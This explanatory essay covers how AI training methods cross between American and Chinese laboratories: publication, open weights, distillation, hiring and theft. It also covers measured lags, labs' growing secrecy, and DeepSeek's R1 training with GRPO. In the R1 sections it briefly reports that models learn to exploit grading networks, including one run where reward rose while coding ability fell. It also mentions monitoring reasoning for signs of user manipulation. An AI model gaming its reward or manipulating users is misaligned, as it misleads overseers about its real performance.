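# How AI techniques cross between rival powers, and which channels could be closed

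## What is transferred between rival AI powers, and through which channels

Most of the companies that train the world's most capable AI models are American or Chinese. They compete for customers, and both governments treat their work as a matter of national security, yet methods invented in one country keep appearing in the other. Much of this happens openly, as researchers publish papers and companies post code and finished models for anyone to download. Engineers also take what they know to new employers. Some companies train their models on answers from a rival's models, and prosecutors have charged employees with stealing files.

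A channel is a way for knowledge of a method, or the capability it produces, to get from one country's developers to another's. The knowledge often starts in a frontier laboratory, a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known American examples; DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai are the nearest Chinese equivalents.

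The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, lists three inputs to AI progress: computing power (compute), algorithmic advances and data. Governments can count the chips that provide computing power or stop them at a port. Algorithmic advances are harder to stop because they are information.

### Better methods as extra chips

Algorithmic progress means better methods that give the same AI capability for less computing power, or more capability for the same amount. If a company needs 10,000 chips running for 100 days to train a model, a method that halves the computing power required lets it train an equally capable model with 5,000 chips in the same time. It could instead use all 10,000 chips to train a model that would have needed 20,000 under the old method. The method has the same effect as doubling the company's chips, and a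 rival that learns it gets the same doubling without buying more chips.

Researchers express this as "effective compute", a term that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, defines in *The least understood driver of AI progress* as the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise treats a fixed stock of hardware with better algorithms as comparable to a larger stock without them.

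Algorithms are improving fast, but nobody knows the rate precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given result halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Later estimates are mostly higher. The Epoch AI essay offers a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. For a country that is behind, the relevant rate is the yearly drop in the computing power needed to reach a level somebody else has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts that drop at about 60-fold, although the result depends on subjective weights for different capability levels.

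"Method" here includes training data as well as algorithms. According to the Epoch AI essay, much of the measured gain probably comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Among algorithmic changes, a few large ones seem to matter far more than the many small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer replacing an older kind of neural network, the LSTM. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training data. Both changes became public through published papers.

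### What a follower can get hold of

A hypothetical technique helps distinguish the things that can cross a border. Suppose Laboratory A sorts its training text by difficulty and shows the model the hardest tenth again at the end of training, and this halves the computing power it needs. Laboratory B, in a rival country, wants the same reduction.

B may learn only that something is possible. For example, A may cut its prices, or one of its executives may mention that the order of the training data matters a great deal. B still has to find the technique, but it now knows the search is worthwhile and can commit people and chips to experiments that had looked risky. If B succeeds, this is called independent rediscovery, which means working out a method without access to the original, often after learning that it is possible. The only channel rediscovery needs is news that the method works, which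 a company that sells a model can hardly avoid spreading.

If A publishes the idea, B doesn't have to search for it, but must still decide how to score the difficulty of a text, write the software and run trials until the settings are right. With A's working code, B can apply the technique to its own data almost at once, though it still has to pay for a full training run.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. If B obtains A's weights, it has A's model without doing a training run and can adapt it to its own purposes. But the weights do not include the sorting program, and B could study them for a long time without discovering the order in which A presented its texts. Because B has gained the capability but not the method, its next model will cost as much as before.

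The last thing transferred is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that papers and code do not fully record. A's engineers know that the technique breaks down on very large models unless they repeat less of the text. They can recognise a jump in the training error that looks alarming but is harmless, and they remember the dozen variants that failed. B can gain this knowledge by hiring one of these engineers or by making the same mistakes itself.

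| Channel | What it carries | What the follower must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and preprints | The news and the idea | Code, trials, chips for training |
| Public code | The idea in working form | Data, chips for training |
| Open weights | A finished model | Chips to run it; the method, unless the developer also publishes it |
| Model outputs | Examples of what a stronger model does | A model of its own to train on them, and access to the stronger one |
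| People | Tacit knowledge and unpublished ideas | Code, data, chips |
| Theft | Whatever the thief can copy: documents, code, weights | Chips, and the skill to use the material |

Three entries in the table need defining. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer discloses the training method and data. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Chinese companies have used it on American models on a large scale. In an early demonstration that the Epoch AI essay cites, a distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the computing power used to train the original. Thieves usually take trade secrets, meaning commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential.

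Chinese developers have used several of these channels at once. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, lists economic espionage, recruiting foreign talent, distillation and embracing open source, and warns against attributing all of China's progress to espionage.

Some methods do not pass through these channels. If every method reached every developer at once, all developers would need about the same computing power for the same capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the computing power they need differs by a factor of up to 61. Methods shared across the field improved efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the period studied. The paper infers that part of the efficiency gain stays proprietary and that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. Secret techniques cannot explain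 all of the difference, though, since models from the same developer also vary a good deal.

### How far behind China is, and how anyone can tell

The usual measure of catching up is the lag, the time since the leader first reached the follower's current capability. Computing it requires a common scale for models tested on different benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the index's underlying method, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together and places both on the same scale.

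In Epoch AI's data, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first American model to beat that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind on its release day. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so Epoch AI repeats this calculation for each date and takes an average.

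Epoch AI found that from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI's closest figure for 2026 compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is a fair stand-in because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. Between January and late May, the open models were four months behind on average, or six if a model must score strictly higher to count as having caught up. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or roughly seven months of progress at the frontier, which Epoch AI finds has been rising by about 14 points a year.

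The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs its own tests, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. In cyber skills it matched a model from February, which implies a lag of four months. A range of four to eight months therefore covers both bodies' figures for the first half of 2026. These figures are already becoming outdated, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had raised the top score on the index to 166 by September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and the institute changed the statistical model behind the index in November.

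Other measures suggest that the gap has nearly or completely closed. Stanford University's AI Index declared it "effectively closed" in spring 2026 because the best American model led by only 2.7%, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). In July, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took as a sign that the lead had gone. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. *On Kimi K3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the model's unofficial score on Epoch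 AI's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. A small percentage lead on a rating scale is compatible with a lag of several months, so the two kinds of figure contradict each other less than the headlines suggest.

It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's institute estimated the lag for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's figure for open models rose from three months to four.

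All these figures depend on models that outsiders can test. Leading American laboratories do not always release their strongest models, and a lag counted from release dates misses any time a model spends inside the company before release. Epoch AI's table lists OpenAI's o3 model as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test CAISI had built, the scores were 42% and 78%. Some of that contrast may arise because the public test has become too easy to separate the best models, but withholding models and tuning them to tests both make the true gap larger than the measured one.

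A lag also doesn't show which channel produced the catching up. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A six-month lag fits that claim, but it fits equally well with China reading papers carefully, hiring well, or inventing most of its methods at home. *On Kimi K3* judges that distillation from Anthropic's model Claude was clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it, and points to Kimi K3's size as another part. A developer could also know every method its rival uses and still trail because it lacks chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Publications* page listed an estimate that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

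### Why methods would matter more under a compute cap

Chips currently matter more than methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, and predicts that no developer will stay in the lead without continuing to increase its compute. If that is right, a leaked method today advances the frontier only modestly.

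A compute cap, an agreed limit on the computing power a party may own or use for training AI, would change this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithms have become two to six times more efficient each year. If the efficiency gain is threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. With the number of chips frozen, it would still grow threefold a year through better methods alone. If a treaty allowed two powers 100,000 chips each, and only one knew a technique that halved the computing power needed for training, that power would have the equivalent of 200,000 chips, and an inspector counting chips would not detect the difference.

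Better methods also weaken the treaty's cap on computing power. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that if a dangerous model takes less computing power every year, the parties must keep lowering the cap, and the necessary hardware eventually becomes small enough to escape monitoring. The paper cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 in a little over six years at the low rate, or in about 20 months at the high rate.

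That arithmetic assumes that methods help small training runs as much as large ones, and they may not. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that it may have been only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 arithmetic operations, which are tiny by current standards. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the run. A cap low enough to keep training runs small would then also hold back some of the benefit of new methods. The evidence is thin, since the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the scale to which their results were extrapolated, and they did not test better data. According to Epoch AI's essay, capabilities recently improved for a year in which training compute hardly grew, and better data is the more likely cause.

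## Frontier laboratories stop publishing their methods

In June 2017 eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced a neural network called the transformer. The paper described the network in enough detail for anyone to build one, and OpenAI used it for the language models that later powered ChatGPT, as Hemmadi recounts in *Publish or profit* (2024). Google published the design because publishing was normal. When technology companies hired academics away from universities in the 2010s, they promised them they could keep publishing, according to Albergotti's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* (2024).

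OpenAI was nearly as open about GPT-3, the language model it presented in May 2020. Its paper gave the model's size (175 billion weights), the number of layers, the main training settings and the share of the training text that came from each source. OpenAI kept the code and weights to itself and offered access over the internet.

The break with open publication came in March 2023 with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI confirmed that the model was a transformer, trained first to predict the next piece of text and then with human feedback on its answers. It withheld the model's size and other details of its architecture, as well as the hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Most of the report covers test results and risks.

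ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, changed laboratories' incentives by showing how much money a company could make from selling a model. Before that, Richard Socher, the head of the AI company You.com, told Hemmadi, "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time". By February 2024 top companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers, Albergotti reported, and Google had shared little about how its Gemini models worked. Later that year OpenAI hid the intermediate reasoning of its o1 model from users.

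In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that DeepMind had also begun vetting papers more strictly (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). It now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved to come out. One of the scientists said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Chinese models lag American ones by about six months, so even a temporary embargo could matter to a follower that relied on papers.

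In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually release a new model with a system card, a document that reports tests of the model's abilities and risks but gives little detail on how the company built it. According to the software vendor Secure Privacy's summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, all three companies have stopped disclosing details such as training code, model size, dataset size and training time for some recent models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, because they worry about trade secrets, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

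Laboratories could next withhold the models themselves. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Their concern is safety, but if a model were withheld, foreign competitors also could not train on its answers and might not learn what it can do.

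### How much publication has fallen

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on 100 kinds of information they might disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the average of 37 in the first edition in 2023. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five.

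That fall is partly because the team changed its list of indicators in 2025 and set a higher bar for several of them. Companies also cooperated less. Of those the team contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. The team had to gather the information on Anthropic itself. Still, some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously shared. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remained one of the top scorers.

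The companies disclose very little that would help a competitor, and many of the 100 points concern other matters, such as usage policies. Wan and colleagues found them most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Google and OpenAI earned no points for information about the model itself, including its size and architecture. Open weights don't guarantee openness about methods. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both release open weights, scored 32 and 26. All these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

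Paper counts give a less clear picture. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyze 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since dropped notably. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also shows industry funding declining after 2020, but suggests that companies have moved to outlets that are cheaper and faster than conferences. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds that Google and Microsoft still have more papers than any university on foundation models, the large general-purpose models at issue here.

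The companies also differ in how much they publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits Google DeepMind with 969 papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, OpenAI with 64 and Anthropic with 62, after adjusting for shared authorship. A company can publish many papers without revealing anything that would help a rival train a better model. Daniel Zhang, who helped set up the transparency index, told Albergotti that big companies still publish many papers but reveal less about how their most advanced models work.

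Outside the frontier laboratories, publication has become much more useful to those trying to catch up. Coakley and colleagues found that 64% of experimental papers in 2024 provided open code and used open data, up from 11% in 2014. They estimate that the number of papers whose results another team could reproduce rose from about 305 a year to about 7,265. The exact totals are unreliable because the estimate relies on a small earlier study, in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers with code and data and five of 15 with data alone. But the growth in open code is large, and researchers in China can download it as easily as those in the United States.

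### What companies still publish, and why

Safety research is the main exception to this secrecy. Anthropic told Albergotti in 2024 that it was committed to publishing all of its safety research but withheld findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Safety research gives competitors less of an advantage, and other developers can use it to make their own models less dangerous.

Outsiders cannot easily tell from published work how much safety research the companies do. For *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 DeepMind papers, and had a Gemini model classify them by title. The share devoted to safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. One reader replied that Finke had missed a separate site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. Another objected that frontier laboratories rarely share research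 that improves frontier models, so nobody outside can know what fraction of their total research is safety work.

Useful methods can also cross borders in safety papers. Safety researchers did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. The method then became a standard step in building commercial chatbots, including Chinese ones.

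Companies also publish evaluations, though not always promptly or in full. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, and a longer report appeared only in late June 2025, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Commercial interests also affect which results companies publish. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that former DeepMind researchers said the company had held back results in which Google's own models did badly and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

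Coakley and colleagues found that since 2018 papers with industry authors have documented their experiments more fully than academic ones, and suggest that companies may now submit mainly work whose code and data no longer give them a competitive edge. The software company ServiceNow, for example, told Hemmadi that it is less likely to publish on technology that it is building into products, and that when it does, it replaces its proprietary datasets with public ones. It keeps a publishing research group partly because papers show customers and potential recruits that it is serious about AI.

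DeepMind's work in the natural sciences long served the same purpose. Its best-known result is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. Priorities have shifted there too. By July 2026 Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

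### How much GPT-3's imitators gained from disclosure

In 2022, before the GPT-4 report, Ben Cottier examined how models like GPT-3 had spread, in a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He compared what the developers of nine models had disclosed and how much time or money this had saved others.

Developers almost always published their architecture and hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns, but five of the nine models came without training code, and only one, GPT-NeoX-20B from the volunteer group EleutherAI, came with its full training dataset. Nobody outside the developers could download the weights of a GPT-3-like model until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, two years after GPT-3. Cottier also found that developers, including the Chinese company Inspur with its model Yuan 1.0, copied OpenAI's practice of offering access to a model without releasing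 it.

He then estimated what difference the main disclosures had made, or would have made.

| What OpenAI did | Cottier's best guess of the effect | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Published GPT-3's hyperparameters | Saved 8% of the compute cost of a copy, about $440,000 | 1% to 20% |
| Published GPT-3's hyperparameters | Brought GPT-NeoX-20B forward by two weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Withheld the training code | Delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months | 1 to 6 months |
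| Withheld the training code | Delayed Meta's OPT-175B by two weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |

A lack of large datasets and code to prepare them delayed EleutherAI by about four more weeks. If the delays did not overlap, secrecy about code and data set this group of part-time volunteers back three months in total. Meta, which had its own money, staff and software, was delayed much less. A Chinese frontier laboratory today resembles Meta more than EleutherAI.

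These estimates are one researcher's guesses, with wide ranges, and they concern a recipe whose main idea everyone already knew. If OpenAI had hidden a new method that halved the compute needed, the loss to others could have been far greater than 8%. Cottier similarly argued that releasing the code for a new state-of-the-art result matters far more than releasing it a year or more later, when leading developers have their own equivalents.

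Cottier put a 70% probability on the top three developers being more closed in every following year than they were in 2022. The GPT-4 report supported his forecast within months, and DeepMind's embargo followed. The transparency index supports it less clearly, because its average rose in 2024 before falling again, but OpenAI dropped from second to fifth among the six companies scored in all three editions. Cottier had noted that even leading companies still had a strong incentive to publish hyperparameters, but OpenAI stopped publishing them.

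He also gave a 70% chance that, over the following five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the frontier and deliberately share what it had. That prediction has held so far, though he named Meta as the candidate and the leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese.

Greater secrecy has not brought back the long delays of the GPT-3 period. Even the 14 months that Chinese developers took to pass GPT-4 were shorter than the two-year wait for a downloadable equivalent of GPT-3. The two intervals measure different things, and far more money and talent entered the field after ChatGPT. The lag might be even shorter without secrecy. But withholding papers did not stop Chinese developers from catching up to within months of the American laboratories.

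### Who advances when the best solution is hidden

Yin and Wang (2026) take a different approach to secrecy in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*. They collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, from superconductors and protein structures to Formula 1 and programming contests. One dataset covers 385 AI tasks and 10,439 algorithms. Every attempt has a score, so they could identify those that set new records.

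Records came in bursts in all nine fields. A field was likely to see another record soon if it had just seen one, but not if it had gone a long time without. To explain this, Yin and Wang built a model in which a solution has many components, each with a score. In a radical attempt, an innovator draws new random scores for every component. In an incremental attempt, the innovator takes the best existing solution and redraws one component's score until it improves, then moves on to the next component.

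If everyone makes only radical attempts, the number of records after n attempts grows like ln n, the natural logarithm of n. If some attempts are incremental, it grows like n / ln n. After 1,000 attempts, these expressions equal about 7 and 145. The difference shows how much progress depends on being able to modify the best solution, though the numbers are not forecasts because the formulas leave out constant factors.

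Under secrecy, only the record holder keeps that ability. In the model, the holder's chance of setting a new record on the next attempt falls like 1 / ln n, where n is the number of attempts so far, while everyone else's falls like 1 / n. The holder's chance is about 22 times an outsider's after 100 attempts and about 145 times after 1,000.

Yin and Wang tested both ideas on contest data. In a series of 19 programming competitions, the organisers first let participants see one another's solutions throughout, and later hid them for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases of the same length. In data-science competitions with hidden solutions, record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for everyone else fell roughly as the model predicts. This second result is weaker evidence because record holders may simply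 be more skilled, which would produce a similar gap.

The authors apply their findings to frontier AI, but they did not test disclosure there. A contestant can copy the leading program and change one line with almost no effort, whereas a laboratory that has read about a better training method must still pay for experiments and a training run. AI companies can also learn about a rival's work in ways that contestants cannot, such as by hiring its engineers. Both differences suggest that publication matters less in AI than in the contests. The study also counts records without measuring their size, so 2.3 times as many records may not mean 2.3 times as much progress.

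### Whether secrecy helps the country that leads

The contest results support both sides of the argument over laboratory secrecy. A company that hides its best method makes it harder for competitors to catch up, but it also slows the whole field, including other companies in its own country.

Suppose three American laboratories each discover a different method that halves the compute needed for training, and that the three methods can be combined. If all three publish, every American laboratory becomes eight times as efficient, and so does a Chinese laboratory that reads the papers. If all three keep their methods secret and nothing leaks, each American laboratory becomes twice as efficient and the Chinese one gains nothing. Secrecy gives the Americans a twofold lead that publishing would not, but each American laboratory gives up three quarters of the efficiency it could have had. A government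 that cares mainly about staying ahead of China might accept that loss, but one that wants better medicines or cheaper software probably would not.

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the Canadian company Cohere, gave some evidence that secrecy delays followers, although she was arguing against secrecy. She told Hemmadi in 2024 that proprietary models were far ahead of open ones at handling images and text together, a technology that arrived after companies had begun to share less. The gap was smaller for pure language models, which the field had started on when everyone was publishing. The two technologies also differed in other ways, including how long open developers had had to work on them.

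Companies also defend secrecy as a safeguard against misuse, but this argument is much stronger for withholding weights than for withholding papers. The Berkeley researcher David Evan Harris, whom Albergotti cites, warns that attackers can download an unsecured system and disable its safety features. Someone who has only a paper still needs the chips, data and staff to train a model, which rules out most criminals but not a rival state.

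The case against secrecy rests largely on examples of organizations developing ideas that came from elsewhere. Josh Albrecht, the chief technology officer of the start-up Imbue, told Albergotti that the most successful AI companies were mostly building on work from Google or academia. Albergotti also cites RISC, a simpler kind of computer processor that IBM conceived in 1975 and set aside because it served no business purpose. Five years later, researchers at Berkeley found out about the idea and developed it with government money, and RISC processors now run nearly every smartphone. If IBM had kept the idea entirely secret, the United States might have waited much longer to benefit from its own invention.

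Hooker feared that closure could set fields back by decades. Nothing so drastic has happened in AI, where the compute needed for a given capability has kept falling fast, though nobody can observe how fast it would have fallen with open publication. Secrecy also makes AI harder for governments to regulate, because its makers explain little about it.

These companies stopped publishing to protect their sales, not because a government told them to. A state that wanted to restrict papers by law would face obstacles of its own. The companies' secrecy has narrowed this channel at no cost to the taxpayer, but it applies to competitors in general, not just those in rival countries. DeepMind's embargo keeps a paper from Anthropic for the same six months as from DeepSeek, and university researchers can still publish the same idea if they find it first.

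## Reasoning models: from OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Researchers call models trained to do this reasoning models. OpenAI kept its training method secret. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but was less accurate on factual questions. DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of its training.

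### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

In its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI credited o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI also described behaviors such as correcting mistakes and changing approach when stuck, and published o1's chains of thought for a few sample problems.

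OpenAI did not publish the details of o1's algorithm, rewards or training data. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. One reason was safety, because OpenAI wanted to check unedited reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating the user, and so could not train the reasoning to be presentable. It also cited "competitive advantage". A rival with the raw text could have trained its own model to imitate it.

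Competitors could still work out a good deal about o1. On launch day, Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* described it as a specialised extension of the familiar trick of asking a model to "think step by step", which a paper had introduced in May 2022. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, three of o1's developers discussed backtracking and the gains from longer thinking.

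None of this settled what the training rewarded. OpenAI might have graded every step of the reasoning or only the final answer, or it might have used tree search, in which the model explores many partial solutions, as chess programs do. Step-by-step grading was a reasonable guess, because Lightman had been the lead author of a 2023 OpenAI paper in favour of it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek tried both step-by-step grading and tree search, and gave up on both. Steps were hard to define and to check for correctness, and a model could learn to exploit the grader. The enormous number of ways a text can continue made tree search difficult. DeepSeek had to pay for these failed experiments even though it knew that a solution existed.

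### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had learned only to predict text. Developers usually show a model worked solutions first. DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper published in Nature in September 2025.

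A program could check the answers. In mathematics, the model scored 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. In programming, its code had to pass a set of tests. A minor rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. DeepSeek's roughly 80,000 reasoning questions also covered science and logic but left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically. DeepSeek also avoided scoring the answers with a second neural network, because a model can learn to get high scores from such a network without solving the problem.

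The algorithm that turns these rewards into changes in the weights is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). DeepSeek researchers had published it in February 2024, seven months before o1. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. The result is called the answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

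Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first and last are correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, along with all the reasoning that led to each, without anyone having to identify which steps were good. Over thousands of questions, habits that tend to lead to correct answers become more common.

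A correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If only one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, while each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model can sometimes solve, which is one reason it depends on a strong base model.

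The advantages then enter the quantity that the training maximises. Each answer contributes

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL

and GRPO averages this over the group. The ratio ρ_i is the probability that the updated model would write answer i, divided by the probability under the model that actually wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio within a set range. If ε were 0.2, for example, the training would gain nothing more from a correct answer once it had become 1.2 times as likely, so a single lucky answer could not change the model too much. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

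GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less computing power. The older standard algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. When DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse at its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. A rival without GRPO could therefore have reached a similar result with more computing power and tuning.

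Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, though the January preprint gave the final score as 71.0%. When the model answered each question several times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, the score was 86.7%. The model's reasoning grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. OpenAI had described much the same habits in o1, and DeepSeek had not shown R1-Zero any examples of them during this training.

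Some of the 2024 exam questions might have been in the base model's training data. DeepSeek removed text that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this does not catch paraphrases. The 2025 exam is a better check because it took place after the training. The finished R1 solved 75% of it and o1 solved 80%, so memorised questions cannot explain most of the gain.

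### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but it mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought and was poor at writing and following instructions. DeepSeek therefore used it to produce training examples for a second model, R1, which the company trained in four stages.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Wins in general chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
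|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Trained the base model on thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Added reinforcement learning on reasoning questions | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Trained the base model again on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Added reinforcement learning on reasoning and general questions | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

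To make the examples for the first stage, DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions and had human annotators and its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite them in a more natural style. The resulting model followed instructions better but was much worse at mathematics. The second stage restored most of the lost mathematical ability, and an extra reward discouraged the model from switching languages.

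For the third stage, DeepSeek had the improved model answer a large set of questions several times each and kept only the correct answers. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other tasks. In the last stage, DeepSeek did use neural networks to score how helpful and harmless the answers were, but only briefly. In one run, the score kept rising while the model got worse at programming, which was the problem DeepSeek had wanted to avoid in R1-Zero.

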